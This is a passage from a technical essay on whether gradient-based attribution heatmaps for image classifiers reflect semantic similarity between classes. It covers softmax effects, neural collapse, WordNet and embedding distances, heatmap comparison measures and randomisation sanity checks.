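where the sum runs over all classes. If every gradient contains s, the weighted sum contains s exactly once, because the probabilities add up to 1, and the subtraction removes it. This makes the probability look like the better target for comparing classes. But the formula subtracts the same weighted average from every class's gradient, and that average creates new resemblances.

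In the husky photograph, flute's probability is negligible, so the gradients for the two animals are approximately

∇p_husky ≈ 0.88 × 0.12 × (g_husky − g_wolf)

∇p_wolf ≈ 0.12 × 0.88 × (g_wolf − g_husky)

These are exact opposites, so a signed method gives husky and wolf maps that are as different as possible, while Saliency, which discards the sign, gives them the same map. Saliency would then appear to reflect semantic similarity very well for this pair, but only because the network splits nearly all the probability between husky and wolf. If it were undecided between husky and flute, those two would have identical Saliency maps instead.

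Probability maps for improbable classes also resemble each other. If the network is almost certain of husky, the probability map for any other class c is a tiny multiple of g_c − g_husky, where g_c is the gradient of the logit for c. Suppose the gradients for husky, flute and trumpet are orthogonal and equally long. The logit maps for flute and trumpet then have a cosine of 0, but their probability maps have a cosine of 0.5 because both include −g_husky.

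*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues that training the same network twice could produce equal outputs and equal probability gradients but very different logit gradients. That favours explaining probabilities if the aim is to explain the network's predictions. But in *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), explaining logits gave better localisation of the relevant region for both gradient-based and integration-based methods, although the results for gradient-based methods fluctuated between the two choices. A study of class similarity should report whether it explained logits or probabilities, because that choice alone can reverse the result for a pair such as husky and wolf.

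### Multiplying every map by the same picture

Input-times-Gradient multiplies every class's gradient by the same pixel values. The inner product of two maps becomes

Σ_i x_i² g_a,i g_b,i

where g_a,i is the gradient of class a at pixel value i. Pixels with large values now count more and pixels with a value of zero don't count at all, whichever classes one compares. In a displayed heatmap this can look like agreement, because the outline of the dog is visible in all the maps. But the multiplication doesn't make opposite scores agree, as the husky and flute maps of the linear model showed.

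Multiplying gradients by the input can make two classes' heatmaps more or less alike. Suppose two classes have gradients of (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine similarity of 0. If the pixel values are (3, 1), the products are (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine similarity is 0.8. If the pixel values are (1, 3), the similarity is −0.8. The result depends on whether the two gradients agree at the brighter pixel.

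Heatmaps can also depend on how the software represents brightness, because this determines which pixels have the value zero. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two networks that gave the same outputs for handwritten digits. One received pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other received the same values minus 1. Plain gradients were identical for the two networks, but Input-times-Gradient and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline differed. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gave the same maps for both networks, because the difference between a picture and a black image doesn't depend on the shift.

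For Integrated Gradients, J varies along the path from the baseline to the picture, but w_c doesn't. One can therefore average the Jacobians first. If J̄ is their average, then

Integrated Gradients_c = (x − x′) ⊙ J̄ᵀ w_c

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. So the maps for all classes share both the image difference and the averaged Jacobian, and differ only through the weights. A function added to every logit doesn't disappear here either. It adds its own Integrated Gradients map to the map of every class.

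### Neural collapse

If only the weight vectors differ between classes, their arrangement becomes important. Papyan and colleagues found that long training pushes it towards a very regular pattern, which they call neural collapse. They trained three types of network on seven image datasets, including CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with one-hot labels and cross-entropy. They continued well beyond the point where the networks classified practically every training picture correctly, and observed four trends:

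- The features of all training pictures in a class gather around the class average.
- The class averages, measured from their common centre, become equally long and equally far apart.
- The weight vectors line up with these averages.
- The network comes to choose the class whose average is nearest to the picture's features.

For C classes, the cosine between any two weight vectors approaches −1/(C − 1), which is −0.5 for three classes and about −0.01 for 100. At that limit, husky's weight vector is equally far from wolf's and flute's. The weight vectors also sum to zero, so their average contributes no shared component to the logits.

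Under neural collapse, then, the weights couldn't make heatmaps similar through a common part or make them follow semantic distance. If J scaled all directions in feature space equally, every pair of gradients for 100 classes would have a cosine of −0.01, the "all maps equally different" pattern. But J doesn't, as the fur example showed, so related classes can still have similar gradients if the photograph mostly affects features that they share.

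Most proofs of neural collapse treat the features as free variables that training can set to any values, whatever the picture. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, object that this leaves out the pictures. A model without pictures can't represent that huskies look like wolves, so it is unsurprising that its classes end up equally spaced.

In such a model, the labels determine the arrangement. *The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (Massion, Makhlouf and Massart, 2026) analyses the model with squared error rather than cross-entropy as the training loss. With one-hot labels and equally large classes, the feature averages are either equally spaced around zero or at right angles to each other, depending on how strongly training penalises the constants b_c. The two arrangements differ only by a shift common to all classes. In the right-angled one, this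 shared component accounts for 1/C of each vector's squared length, or 1% for 100 classes. Massion and colleagues also prove that rotating the label vectors rotates the class weights in the same way. The equal spacing is therefore partly a product of one-hot labels, and semantically augmented labels could produce a different arrangement.

### Class structure that survives training

Real networks approach this symmetry without reaching it, and the remaining deviations can still reflect meaning. Filus and Żarski (2025), in *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks*, measured the cosines between class weight vectors while training six networks on Mini-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They compared these cosines with distances in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meanings. Agreement between the two rose rapidly early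 in training, although the training objective didn't require it.

The weights of the most similar classes moved closer together until about epoch 15 in the convolutional networks and epoch 40 in the vision transformers. They then moved apart towards right angles and stabilised. Filus and Żarski report consistent results on CIFAR-100. Their index of agreement is the cosine between two tables of non-negative numbers. This can be fairly high even for unrelated tables, so the rise during training is better evidence than the level it reaches.

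This is compatible with neural collapse. Papyan and colleagues measured how far the cosines are from equal, while Filus and Żarski measured whether their pattern matches WordNet. If husky's cosine is 0.03 with wolf and −0.02 with flute, husky is almost equally far from both but still closer to wolf. Papyan and colleagues also trained with stochastic gradient descent and no data augmentation, whereas Filus and Żarski trained with Adam and randomly altered the pictures. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) claims that the optimiser affects whether collapse appears at all.

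Yang and colleagues found that a network's features can still separate classes that its training labels merge. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as airplane with dog, and trained a network on the five merged labels until its features had apparently collapsed into five groups. Within each group, the pictures still formed two clusters, which remained visible after 1,000 epochs of training. An automatic clustering method recovered the original classes well enough to train a ten-class classifier with 93% accuracy on new pictures.

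This experiment shows that features keep visual distinctions that weren't needed to predict the labels. Because the pairs were arbitrary, it doesn't show that the features of related classes lie close together. J describes how the features respond to the picture, so it can contain visual structure that makes some pairs of maps more alike than others, even when the weights are almost equally spaced. How much of this structure reaches the heatmaps has to be measured.

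### Methods that ignore the class

DeconvNet and guided backpropagation, two relatives of Saliency, give nearly the same map for every class for a different reason. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) explains that both methods essentially reconstruct parts of the input picture, which is unrelated to the network's decision. At each ReLU, both discard the negative part of the signal coming back from the output, and guided backpropagation also blocks the units that were inactive on the forward pass. The resulting maps are sharper than plain gradients.

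Sixt and colleagues (2020) extended the criticism to several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation and related methods. In *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) summarise the finding by saying that these attributions do not depend on the parameters in the classification layers. Since w_c is one of those parameters, the choice of class has almost no effect on the map.

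Repeatedly multiplying the backward signal by matrices of positive numbers can make heatmaps for different classes resemble each other. Suppose the backward pass starts from (1, 0) for husky and (0, 1) for flute, and each layer turns (a, b) into (2a + b, a + 2b). After one layer the signals are (2, 1) and (1, 2), with a cosine similarity of 0.8. After two layers they are (5, 4) and (4, 5), with a cosine of 0.98, and after four layers the cosine is above 0.999. Each layer triples the sum of the two numbers but leaves their difference unchanged, so the part that distinguishes the classes becomes negligible by comparison.

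This problem isn't built into plain gradients, because they keep the negative weights. If each layer turns (a, b) into (2a − b, −a + 2b), it triples the difference and leaves the sum unchanged. After two layers, husky has (5, −4) and flute has (−4, 5), with a cosine of −0.98. The proof about positive tables therefore doesn't apply to Saliency, Input-times-Gradient or Integrated Gradients. But Saliency takes absolute values, which turns these gradients into (5, 4) and (4, 5), nearly the same map. Whenever one direction dominates J, all classes have similar gradients up to sign.

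Rebuffi and colleagues' measurements fit this account. For 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they correlated the map for VGG16's most likely class with the map for its least likely class. The correlation was close to 1 for guided backpropagation. It was negative for the signed gradient summed over channels and for gradient times activation, the equivalent of Input-times-Gradient inside the network. They define their framework on the training loss, where any component shared by all logits cancels, so the negative correlations don't rule out a shared component in logit maps.

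### Predictions for the three methods

In terms of the weights and the Jacobian, the three maps for a class c are as follows.

| Method | Map for class c | Common to all classes | If w_c changes sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | \|Jᵀ w_c\| | J | same map |
| Input-times-Gradient | x ⊙ Jᵀ w_c | J and x | opposite map |
| Integrated Gradients | (x − x′) ⊙ J̄ᵀ w_c | J̄ and x − x′ | opposite map |

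Saliency should give similar maps for all classes, with only small differences between related and unrelated pairs. If the class gradients share a large component, their cosines are already high, and taking absolute values changes little because most pixels have the same sign for every class. If the shared component is small, taking absolute values itself makes the maps similar. If the scores of two classes follow a joint normal distribution across pixels, two unrelated gradients have a cosine of 0 with their signs and about 0.64 without them. Gradients with cosines of 0.5 and −0.5 both give about 0.72 without signs, so Saliency can't distinguish a fairly similar class from a fairly opposite one.

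Input-times-Gradient should spread the classes over a wider range because it keeps the sign of the evidence. Its maps can follow semantic distance if related classes have similar weights or if the photograph mostly affects features that they share. Its weakness is that it uses J only at the photograph. In photograph B, the fur feature had almost levelled off, and husky's gradient had a cosine of −0.8 with wolf's. If the two pixel values are equal, Input-times-Gradient gives the same −0.8 and places flute closer to husky than wolf is.

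Integrated Gradients should do better in such a case. Suppose the class scores respond more strongly to fur in the darker images along the path, so that the average derivative for fur is 3 instead of 1, the same as for the markings. With equal pixel differences, the husky map then has a cosine of 0 with the wolf map and −0.71 with the flute map, so wolf is again the closer class. Integrated Gradients has this advantage only if related classes share the evidence that has levelled off. If the evidence that separates them has levelled off instead, averaging makes their maps less alike. In a ReLU network without biases, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline has no advantage over Input-times-Gradient.

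## Measuring class distance and heatmap distance

Testing these predictions requires a class distance d(a, b) and a heatmap distance D(H_a, H_b) for every pair of classes. Neither distance has a standard definition, and changing either definition can change the result even if the heatmaps stay the same.

### Distance in a taxonomy

The simplest class distance counts levels in a hierarchy with the classes at the bottom. The distance between two classes is the number of levels from them up to their lowest common ancestor, the smallest group that contains both. For example, *maple* and *oak* both belong to *trees*, one level up, so their distance is 1.

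CIFAR-100 sorts its classes into 20 groups of five. In this original taxonomy, each class is at distance 1 from the 4 others in its group and at distance 2 from the other 95. Perotti and colleagues also use an extended taxonomy, which adds levels of 8, 4 and 2 groups below a common root, so distances run from 0 to 5. *Hierarchy-based Image Embeddings for Semantic Image Retrieval* divides the height of the common ancestor by the height of the whole tree, which puts every distance between 0 and 1. On that scale, maple and oak are 0.5 apart in the original taxonomy and 0.2 apart in the extended one. Because the values depend on how many levels the taxonomy's designers chose to include, the ranking of classes by distance is more reliable than the size of the differences between distances.

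A tree can't place a class between two groups. If husky and wolf share a group that excludes flute, then flute is as far from wolf as it is from husky, so the taxonomy can't be used to predict which of the two animals should have the heatmap closer to flute's.

WordNet is a much larger hierarchy, with branches of very different depth. Wu-Palmer similarity tries to allow for this by comparing the depth of the common ancestor, counted from the root, with the depths of the two classes:

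Wu-Palmer(a, b) = 2 × depth(common ancestor) / (depth(a) + depth(b))

The similarity score approaches 0 for unrelated classes and equals 1 for identical ones. As an example, we can use three classes whose full WordNet paths are listed in *Semantic Depth Matters* (Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski, 2025). *Golden retriever* is at depth 18, *garbage truck* at 12 and *coral reef* at 8. The deepest ancestor shared by the retriever and the truck is *whole*, at depth 4. The deepest ancestor either shares with the reef is *object*, at depth 3.

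| Pair | Depth of common ancestor | Steps along the tree | Wu-Palmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever and truck | 4 | 22 | 0.27 |
| Retriever and reef | 3 | 20 | 0.23 |
| Truck and reef | 3 | 14 | 0.30 |

The retriever is closer to the truck by Wu-Palmer similarity but closer to the reef by number of steps. WordNet has many more levels for dogs than for reefs, and the two formulas treat the extra levels differently. Such conflicts matter less for closely related classes. For example, another breed at depth 17 would have a Wu-Palmer similarity of 0.8 to the retriever if their lowest shared ancestor were *dog*, at depth 14.

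Using WordNet requires matching each class name to the right meaning. Filus and colleagues found that the default entry for the CIFAR-100 class *plate* was home plate in baseball, and they corrected such cases by hand.

### Distance between words

Word embeddings can provide a class distance without a hierarchy. With GloVe, which Perotti and colleagues used, the distance can be one minus the cosine of two words' vectors. It varies continuously, so it produces fewer ties than a tree with five levels. But GloVe has one vector per spelling, so the two meanings of *plate* share a vector and nobody can separate them by hand.

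Another difference is that taxonomies measure semantic similarity (whether two things are of the same kind), while embeddings measure something closer to relatedness, which also covers things that merely occur together. This is why *sea* is close to *shark* and *dolphin* in the embeddings but not in the taxonomy. In a two-dimensional plot of Perotti and colleagues' GloVe-based labels, *sea* also appears near *crab*, *crocodile*, *otter*, *turtle* and *whale*. The plot is only a rough guide, because reducing 100 dimensions to two distorts distances, but the grouping is what one would expect from embeddings learned from text.

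The two kinds of closeness can have opposite consequences for heatmaps. Husky and wolf are the same kind of thing, so both labels could describe the same pixels. Sea and shark are related because sharks live in the sea, but in a photograph of a shark, a good *shark* map would highlight the animal and a good *sea* map would highlight the water. These maps would count as a failure under a GloVe distance, because the words are closely related and the maps barely overlap, but as a success under the taxonomy, which places the two classes far apart. The taxonomy is the better default for a question about husky and wolf.

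### Classes that are alike in meaning but not in looks

A network trained on one-hot labels can learn about class similarity only from the pictures. Researchers therefore need to establish how far semantic distance predicts visual distance before looking at any heatmap.

Brust and Denzler (2018), in *Not just a matter of semantics*, measured the semantic and visual similarity of every pair of classes in CIFAR-100. They averaged five semantic measures, all based on WordNet, and five visual ones. Four of the visual measures compare test pictures directly: the mean squared and mean absolute differences between pixels, a structural similarity index that compares local patterns, and the distance between descriptors that summarise the layout of a scene. The fifth is how often five trained networks confused the two classes.

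The rank correlation between visual and semantic similarity was weak, at 0.23. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put all pairs in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation disappeared when Brust and Denzler shuffled the classes within the taxonomy. They also tried a baseline based only on whether two classes are identical, which reached 0.17.

The comparison of 0.23 with 0.17 misleadingly makes the taxonomy look almost useless. Only 1% of the pairs match a class with itself. Even if those pairs had the top ranks on both measures, they would add only about 0.03 to the correlation, so the correlation for pairs of different classes would still be about 0.2.

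The low figure may be partly due to the visual measures, which agreed with one another at only 0.17 on average, while the semantic ones agreed at 0.89. Brust and Denzler point out that shifting a picture by one pixel significantly changes its pixel-by-pixel difference from other pictures. Confusions between classes correlated better with the taxonomy, at 0.39, compared with 0.21 for the baseline and 0.21 between confusions and the other four visual measures. A trained network thus seems to group the classes more as WordNet does than a comparison of raw pixels would.

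One exception is the pair orchid and sunflower, which are close in WordNet because both are flowers but look quite different. The three pairs with the strongest disagreement all combined *forest* with an animal usually pictured against a forest-like background. A picture of a deer among trees resembles a picture of a forest, however far apart the two words are in WordNet. If the deer and forest heatmaps of such a picture were alike, that would count against the method under WordNet distance.

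### Which classes have similar weights

A class distance can also come from the network's weights. Filus and Domańska (2025), in *How CNNs and ViTs perceive similarities between categories*, computed the cosine between the last-layer weight vectors w_c of every pair of classes in 42 networks trained on ImageNet. They compared the results with WordNet's path similarity, which is 1 / (1 + the number of steps between two classes).

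The rank correlations ranged from 0.079 for a small MobileViT to 0.375 for VGG19. All were positive, though none of the networks had learned from WordNet, but even the highest was modest. Filus and Domańska also report the cosine between the two tables of similarities. This is again a poor guide, because the MobileViT had a cosine of 0.818 despite its low rank correlation, and no network exceeded 0.857.

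The individual neighbours explain much of the disagreement, and they often make WordNet look like the worse guide.

| Class | Closest in WordNet | Closest by weights in ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger shark | hammerhead, white shark, electric ray | white shark, hammerhead, scuba diver |
| Ski | lighter, pick, remote control | snowmobile, alp, ski mask |
| Sleeping bag | mailbag, backpack, purse | mountain tent, stretcher, studio couch |

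For the shark, the two lists mostly agree. For the ski, WordNet's neighbours are other artefacts, while the network's are things that appear in photographs with skis. Filus and Domańska found other mismatches that come from the dataset. ImageNet's *missile* and *projectile* folders share some pictures, and the folder for *tiger cat*, a kind of domestic cat, contains many tigers. A network is unlikely to learn a real difference between classes whose pictures overlap, so differences between their heatmaps don't mean much.

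Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski looked only at the strongest similarities. They trained eight networks on Mini-ImageNet, linked classes with similar weights into a tree, and looked up the depth of the common ancestor in WordNet for each link. The average depth was about 7 to 8 for the networks, compared with 8 to 9 for links built from WordNet itself. They consider 7 to 8 specific, but in their example *animal* is at depth 7 and *wheeled vehicle* at depth 8. This average shows that the networks mostly link animals with animals and vehicles with vehicles, but it is weaker evidence that the networks put huskies closer to wolves than to cats.

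Some links had little to do with kinship. One network linked *coral reef* with *rock beauty*, a fish that lives on reefs. Another linked *toucan* with *green mamba*, a snake, possibly because both have green markings and appear against similar backgrounds.

A network's mistakes provide a second model-based distance between classes. If a network calls 12 of 100 husky pictures wolves and 8 of 100 wolf pictures huskies, the average confusion rate of 0.10 measures the similarity of the two classes. Filus and Żarski (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, computed both weight-based and confusion-based similarity during training and found that the confusions came to agree with both the weights and WordNet. They scored each mistake by where the wrong answer ranked in a list of all classes, sorted by WordNet similarity to the correct one. By the end of training, the wrong answer was on average roughly a quarter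 of the way down the list, whereas random mistakes would average halfway. They also found that networks with similar accuracy could differ in how well their weights agreed with WordNet, so a heatmap result from one network may not hold for another with the same accuracy.

An accurate network never confuses most pairs of classes, so confusion rates give husky a similarity of zero to flute, trumpet and teapot alike. Comparing weights gives every pair its own value and needs no test pictures.

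### Why the model's own distance belongs in the results

Suppose the husky heatmap is no closer to the wolf heatmap than to the flute heatmap. WordNet distance alone can't show whether the network or the attribution method is responsible, but comparing the classes' last-layer weights can help. If husky's weights are no closer to wolf's than to flute's, there is little similarity in the last layer for the heatmaps to reflect. If they are much closer, the similarity was lost between the last layer and the finished heatmap, through the Jacobian, a step such as taking absolute values, or noise.

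If heatmap distances follow the weights but not WordNet, the maps may accurately reflect a network that groups skis with snowmobiles. In that case, reporting only the WordNet result would wrongly suggest that the heatmap method is at fault.

Good agreement with the weights doesn't prove that an explanation is good, because the gradient of a logit is Jᵀw_c, which builds some agreement into the calculation. The weight distance between two classes is also the same for every photograph, while the similarity of their gradients changes with the photograph, as the fur and markings example showed.

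The average weight vector of all classes needs to be subtracted from each class's weights before they are used. Otherwise, as with gradients, an arbitrary component shared by all classes can make their weights look alike without affecting any probability. Confusion rates don't have this problem because they depend only on predictions.

### Differences, correlations and overlaps

For the heatmap distance, take an invented picture of six pixels with a map for the correct class, husky, and for two other classes:

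- husky: (6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1)
- wolf: (5, 6, 4, 3, 1, 2)
- flute: (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6)

Compared with the husky map, the wolf map swaps two pairs of neighbouring values, and the flute map reverses the whole order. Any reasonable measure should put the wolf map closer to the husky map than the flute map is.

The mean absolute difference, already used for the linear model, is 4/6 (0.67) for husky and wolf and 18/6 (3) for husky and flute. It is easy to interpret if all maps have the same scale. If they don't, it combines differences in where the evidence is with differences in how large the scores are.

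The Pearson correlation between two heatmaps is the cosine of their scores after subtracting each map's average. Multiplying a map by 10 or adding 10 to every pixel therefore doesn't change it. But subtracting the average also loses the distinction between positive scores and negative ones, which are evidence against the class. For example, the maps (−2, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2) have a correlation of 1, although only the first contains negative evidence. Their plain cosine, which doesn't subtract the averages, is 0.63.

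Spearman correlation replaces every score with its rank and then computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. It is 0.886 for husky and wolf and −1 for husky and flute. Pearson gives the same two values here only because all three maps contain the numbers 1 to 6. The two measures can differ greatly when a single pixel is very bright. For example, the maps (100, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5) and (100, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1) have a Pearson correlation above 0.99 and a Spearman correlation of −0.14.

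Pearson and Spearman correlations can differ without either being wrong, because Pearson mostly measures agreement on the few brightest pixels, while Spearman gives every pixel the same weight. A CIFAR-100 image has 1,024 pixels. If only 100 of them matter for a class, the Spearman correlation depends largely on the order of the other 924, which may be noise.

Perotti and colleagues convert the Spearman correlation into a distance between 0 and 1. One formula that does this is (1 − correlation)/2, which gives 0.06 for wolf and 1 for flute. Two uncorrelated maps have a distance of 0.5, and only maps with exactly opposite rankings have a distance of 1.

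Top-k overlap takes the k highest-scoring pixels in each heatmap and divides the number that appear in both sets by the number that appear in either. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) uses the same fraction to check whether a heatmap's top pixels coincide with a patch designed to fool the network. For k = 2, husky and wolf share both pixels and have an overlap of 1, while husky and flute share none and have an overlap of 0. For k = 1, husky and wolf also have an overlap of 0, as husky and flute do, because wolf's brightest pixel is husky's second brightest. For k = 5, both overlaps are 0.67. So the choice of k alone can determine whether wolf and flute differ in their overlap with husky.

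Top-k overlap doesn't account for the order of pixels within the top set or for anything outside it, which in signed maps includes evidence against the class. It should be compared with the overlap expected by chance, which is about 0.05 for two random maps when k is 10% of the pixels.

### Deletion curves

Perotti and colleagues devised two further measures, one of which is the deletion curve distance. Both use the correct class's heatmap as the reference.

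1. Rank the pixels by their score in the reference map, highest first.
2. Remove the top pixel from both maps and add up the scores that remain in each.
3. Continue down the ranking until no pixels are left.
4. Compare the two curves of remaining totals.

In the example, the totals are:

| Pixels removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 21 | 15 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
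| Wolf | 21 | 16 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Flute | 21 | 20 | 18 | 15 | 11 | 6 | 0 |

The paper does not specify how to compare the curves. If distance is the average gap between two curves over the seven points, wolf is 0.29 from husky and flute is 5.

The deletion curve distance compares two lists of scores without running the network on an altered picture, so a small distance is not evidence that either map is faithful. Its name is easy to confuse with the well-known deletion test, which Gevaert and colleagues describe. That test masks the highest-scoring pixels in the picture and measures how fast the network's output falls, to check whether those pixels matter to the network.

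Because the measure compares running totals, swaps between pixels of similar rank affect it only slightly. Wolf's first two scores are both wrong, but the totals agree again after two removals. Removing pixels in blocks saves time, but then changes within a block don't count at all. Signed maps cause more trouble because their totals can be negative and removing a pixel with a negative score can raise the curve. The result can also depend on which of the two maps is the reference.

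### Progressive binarisation

Binarising a heatmap turns it into a mask that is 1 wherever the score reaches a threshold and 0 elsewhere. Progressive binarisation does this repeatedly.

1. Choose a series of thresholds from the scores in the reference map.
2. Apply the first threshold to both maps.
3. Measure how far the two masks intersect.
4. Repeat for the other thresholds and combine the results.

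Perotti and colleagues give neither the number of thresholds nor the formula for combining the results. The example below uses five thresholds and the same overlap fraction as before.

| Threshold | Husky mask | Wolf mask | Flute mask | Husky and wolf | Husky and flute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 1 | 0 |
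| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Each mask lists the indices of the pixels that score above a cut-off. The distance between two classes' heatmaps is one minus the average overlap of their masks. The average overlap with husky is 0.73 for wolf and 0.20 for flute, so the distances are 0.27 and 0.80. The measure ignores how far a score exceeds the cut-off, but it uses several cut-offs, which makes it less arbitrary than top-k overlap with a single k.

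The overlap formula matters because if it only counts shared pixels, without dividing by the number in either mask, a map with high scores everywhere agrees perfectly with any reference.

### Changing only the scale

Multiplying the wolf map by 10 gives (50, 60, 40, 30, 10, 20). The pattern is the same, and the map looks identical to the original when software rescales it for display. The table shows each measure for the original maps and for wolf maps with values ten times larger or smaller. For the correlations and the overlap, a higher number means more similar maps.

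| Measure, compared with husky | Wolf | Flute | Wolf × 10 | Wolf ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute difference | 0.67 | 3 | 31.5 | 3.15 |
| Deletion curve distance | 0.29 | 5 | 74.9 | 7.2 |
| Progressive binarisation distance | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.886 | −1 | 0.886 | 0.886 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.886 | −1 | 0.886 | 0.886 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

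The mean absolute difference rises from 0.67 to 31.5, so flute is now much closer to husky than wolf is. The deletion curve distance also reverses the order. Progressive binarisation still works with the larger map but fails with the smaller one, because no pixel of the shrunken wolf map reaches even the lowest threshold.

Real heatmaps of one photograph differ in scale between classes. A class with longer weight vectors has larger gradients. Integrated Gradients scores add up to the change in the logit, which may be 5 for husky and −2 for flute. Scales differ most when the target is the probability, since the gradient of p_c contains the factor p_c. In the husky photograph, flute has a probability of about 0.1%, so its map is close to zero everywhere. The mean absolute difference between husky and any such improbable class is then roughly the average absolute score in husky's map, so all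 improbable classes would seem equally far from husky, whatever their maps look like.

Perotti and colleagues do not describe any rescaling before they compute the mean absolute difference, the deletion curves or the binarised masks, so differences in scale between classes may have affected their distances.

### Normalising the maps

The safest general remedy is to divide each map by its length, the square root of the sum of its squared scores. This keeps the signs and leaves zero scores at zero. Gevaert and colleagues rescale maps this way to make attribution methods comparable when they test how much small changes to a picture alter its heatmap. In the example, the mean absolute difference from husky becomes 0.07 for wolf and 0.31 for flute, whether or not the wolf map was multiplied by 10.

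Stretching each map so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1 is a poor choice for signed maps. It turns both (−2, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2) into (0, 0.5, 1), so the evidence against the class in the first map is lost. One extreme pixel can also compress all the others into a narrow range. Dividing by the sum of the scores fails when positive and negative scores nearly cancel.

Progressive binarisation can also use separate thresholds for each map, for example at its top 10%, 20% and 30% of pixels. The measure then becomes top-k overlap for several values of k and is unaffected by the maps' scales.

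Normalisation discards the size of a map, which can be informative. A map that is a thousand times weaker than husky's may be mostly rounding error, and rescaling would make it look as definite as any other. A study should therefore report the original lengths of the maps along with the distances. A map that is zero everywhere has no direction to compare, so the study has to leave it out and report how many such maps there were.

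None of these steps corrects for small shifts in position. All six measures compare maps pixel by pixel, so if the husky and wolf maps both highlight an ear but on alternate pixels, they count as different. Averaging the scores over small blocks before comparing them shows whether the maps agree at a coarser scale. In signed maps, opposite scores within a block cancel, so averaging absolute scores as well is worthwhile.

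### Reporting more than one measure

Perotti and colleagues note that there is no agreed way to compare heatmaps. If a study uses only one measure, readers may suspect that it was chosen because it gave the best result. Gevaert and colleagues found that measures of heatmap quality that seem to have the same purpose assess different properties, and that results on one dataset don't necessarily hold on another.

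A reasonable minimum for comparing heatmaps is the mean absolute difference after rescaling to unit length, the Spearman correlation, and the top-k overlap for several values of k. Disagreements between these are informative because they measure different things. If the heatmaps for husky and wolf have a high top-k overlap but a low Spearman correlation, they share most of their brightest pixels but rank the fainter ones differently. One should choose the measures, the values of k and the treatment of signs before looking at the results.

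Even when heatmaps are scaled to unit length, raw distances are not comparable across methods. Saliency scores are never negative, so two unrelated Saliency maps are usually closer together than two unrelated Input-times-Gradient maps. It is fairer to compare how well each method orders the classes. For each photograph, one can compute the rank correlation between the heatmap distances from the correct class and the class distances, then average the correlations over photographs. Repeating this with class distances from the taxonomy and from the network's weights shows which of the two the heatmaps follow more closely. Because each correlation is computed within a single photograph, photographs with unusually large distances do not dominate the average.

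In the original CIFAR-100 taxonomy, only 4 of the 99 other classes are at distance 1 from a given class, so an average over all pairs would almost entirely reflect distant classes. The near and far groups therefore need separate averages. For any single photograph, the near average will be less certain than the far one.

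## Failure modes of the maps and the controls they call for

Heatmap distances can follow a taxonomy for reasons unrelated to what the network learned about the classes, and noise or a poor setting can hide a real order. Researchers have tested the three methods for several such failures, but mostly on the map of a single class, so their results don't directly show how these failures would affect a comparison between classes.

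### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that a heatmap can't explain what a network learned if it looks the same after the learned weights are destroyed. They replaced the weights of a trained Inception V3 with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output layer down to the input. At each stage they compared the new heatmaps with the originals by rank correlation, using both signed and absolute values.

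The gradient map changed markedly, so it counts as passing the randomization test. Input-times-Gradient and Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, the bird's outline was still visible after several stages of randomization, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores reflected this. The rank correlation of the signed scores, however, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

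The difference follows from the formula Jᵀw_c. Randomising the last layer replaces w_c but leaves J unchanged. A pixel that affects many features therefore still tends to get a score of large magnitude, but with a random sign.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks reproduced more than 95% of those labels. The gradient maps again changed substantially. The Integrated Gradients and Input-times-Gradient maps changed mainly in sign and still showed the handwritten digit, so an analyst could have mistaken them for sensible explanations.

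Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object that noisy maps score too well on the weight test. A common score is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical maps and close to 0, the best result in this test, for unrelated ones. SSIM depends on the covariance between the two maps. A map of random speckle has no covariance with any other map, so it scores close to 0 without containing any information about the network. Plain gradients may therefore do well partly because they are noisy.

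Their other objection is that an accurate map should keep some of its structure after randomisation. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake or grass, the layers above them can't either, whether their weights are trained or random. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, even the output can stay similar. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits before and after were clearly correlated, so the heatmap should be expected to stay similar too.

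They also found that guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat all three gradient methods in an occlusion test, which covers highlighted regions with blurred patches and measures how the output changes. This is a reason not to rank methods by the randomisation test alone. But guided backpropagation barely distinguishes between classes, so a good occlusion score for one class is no evidence that a method's heatmaps differ between classes.

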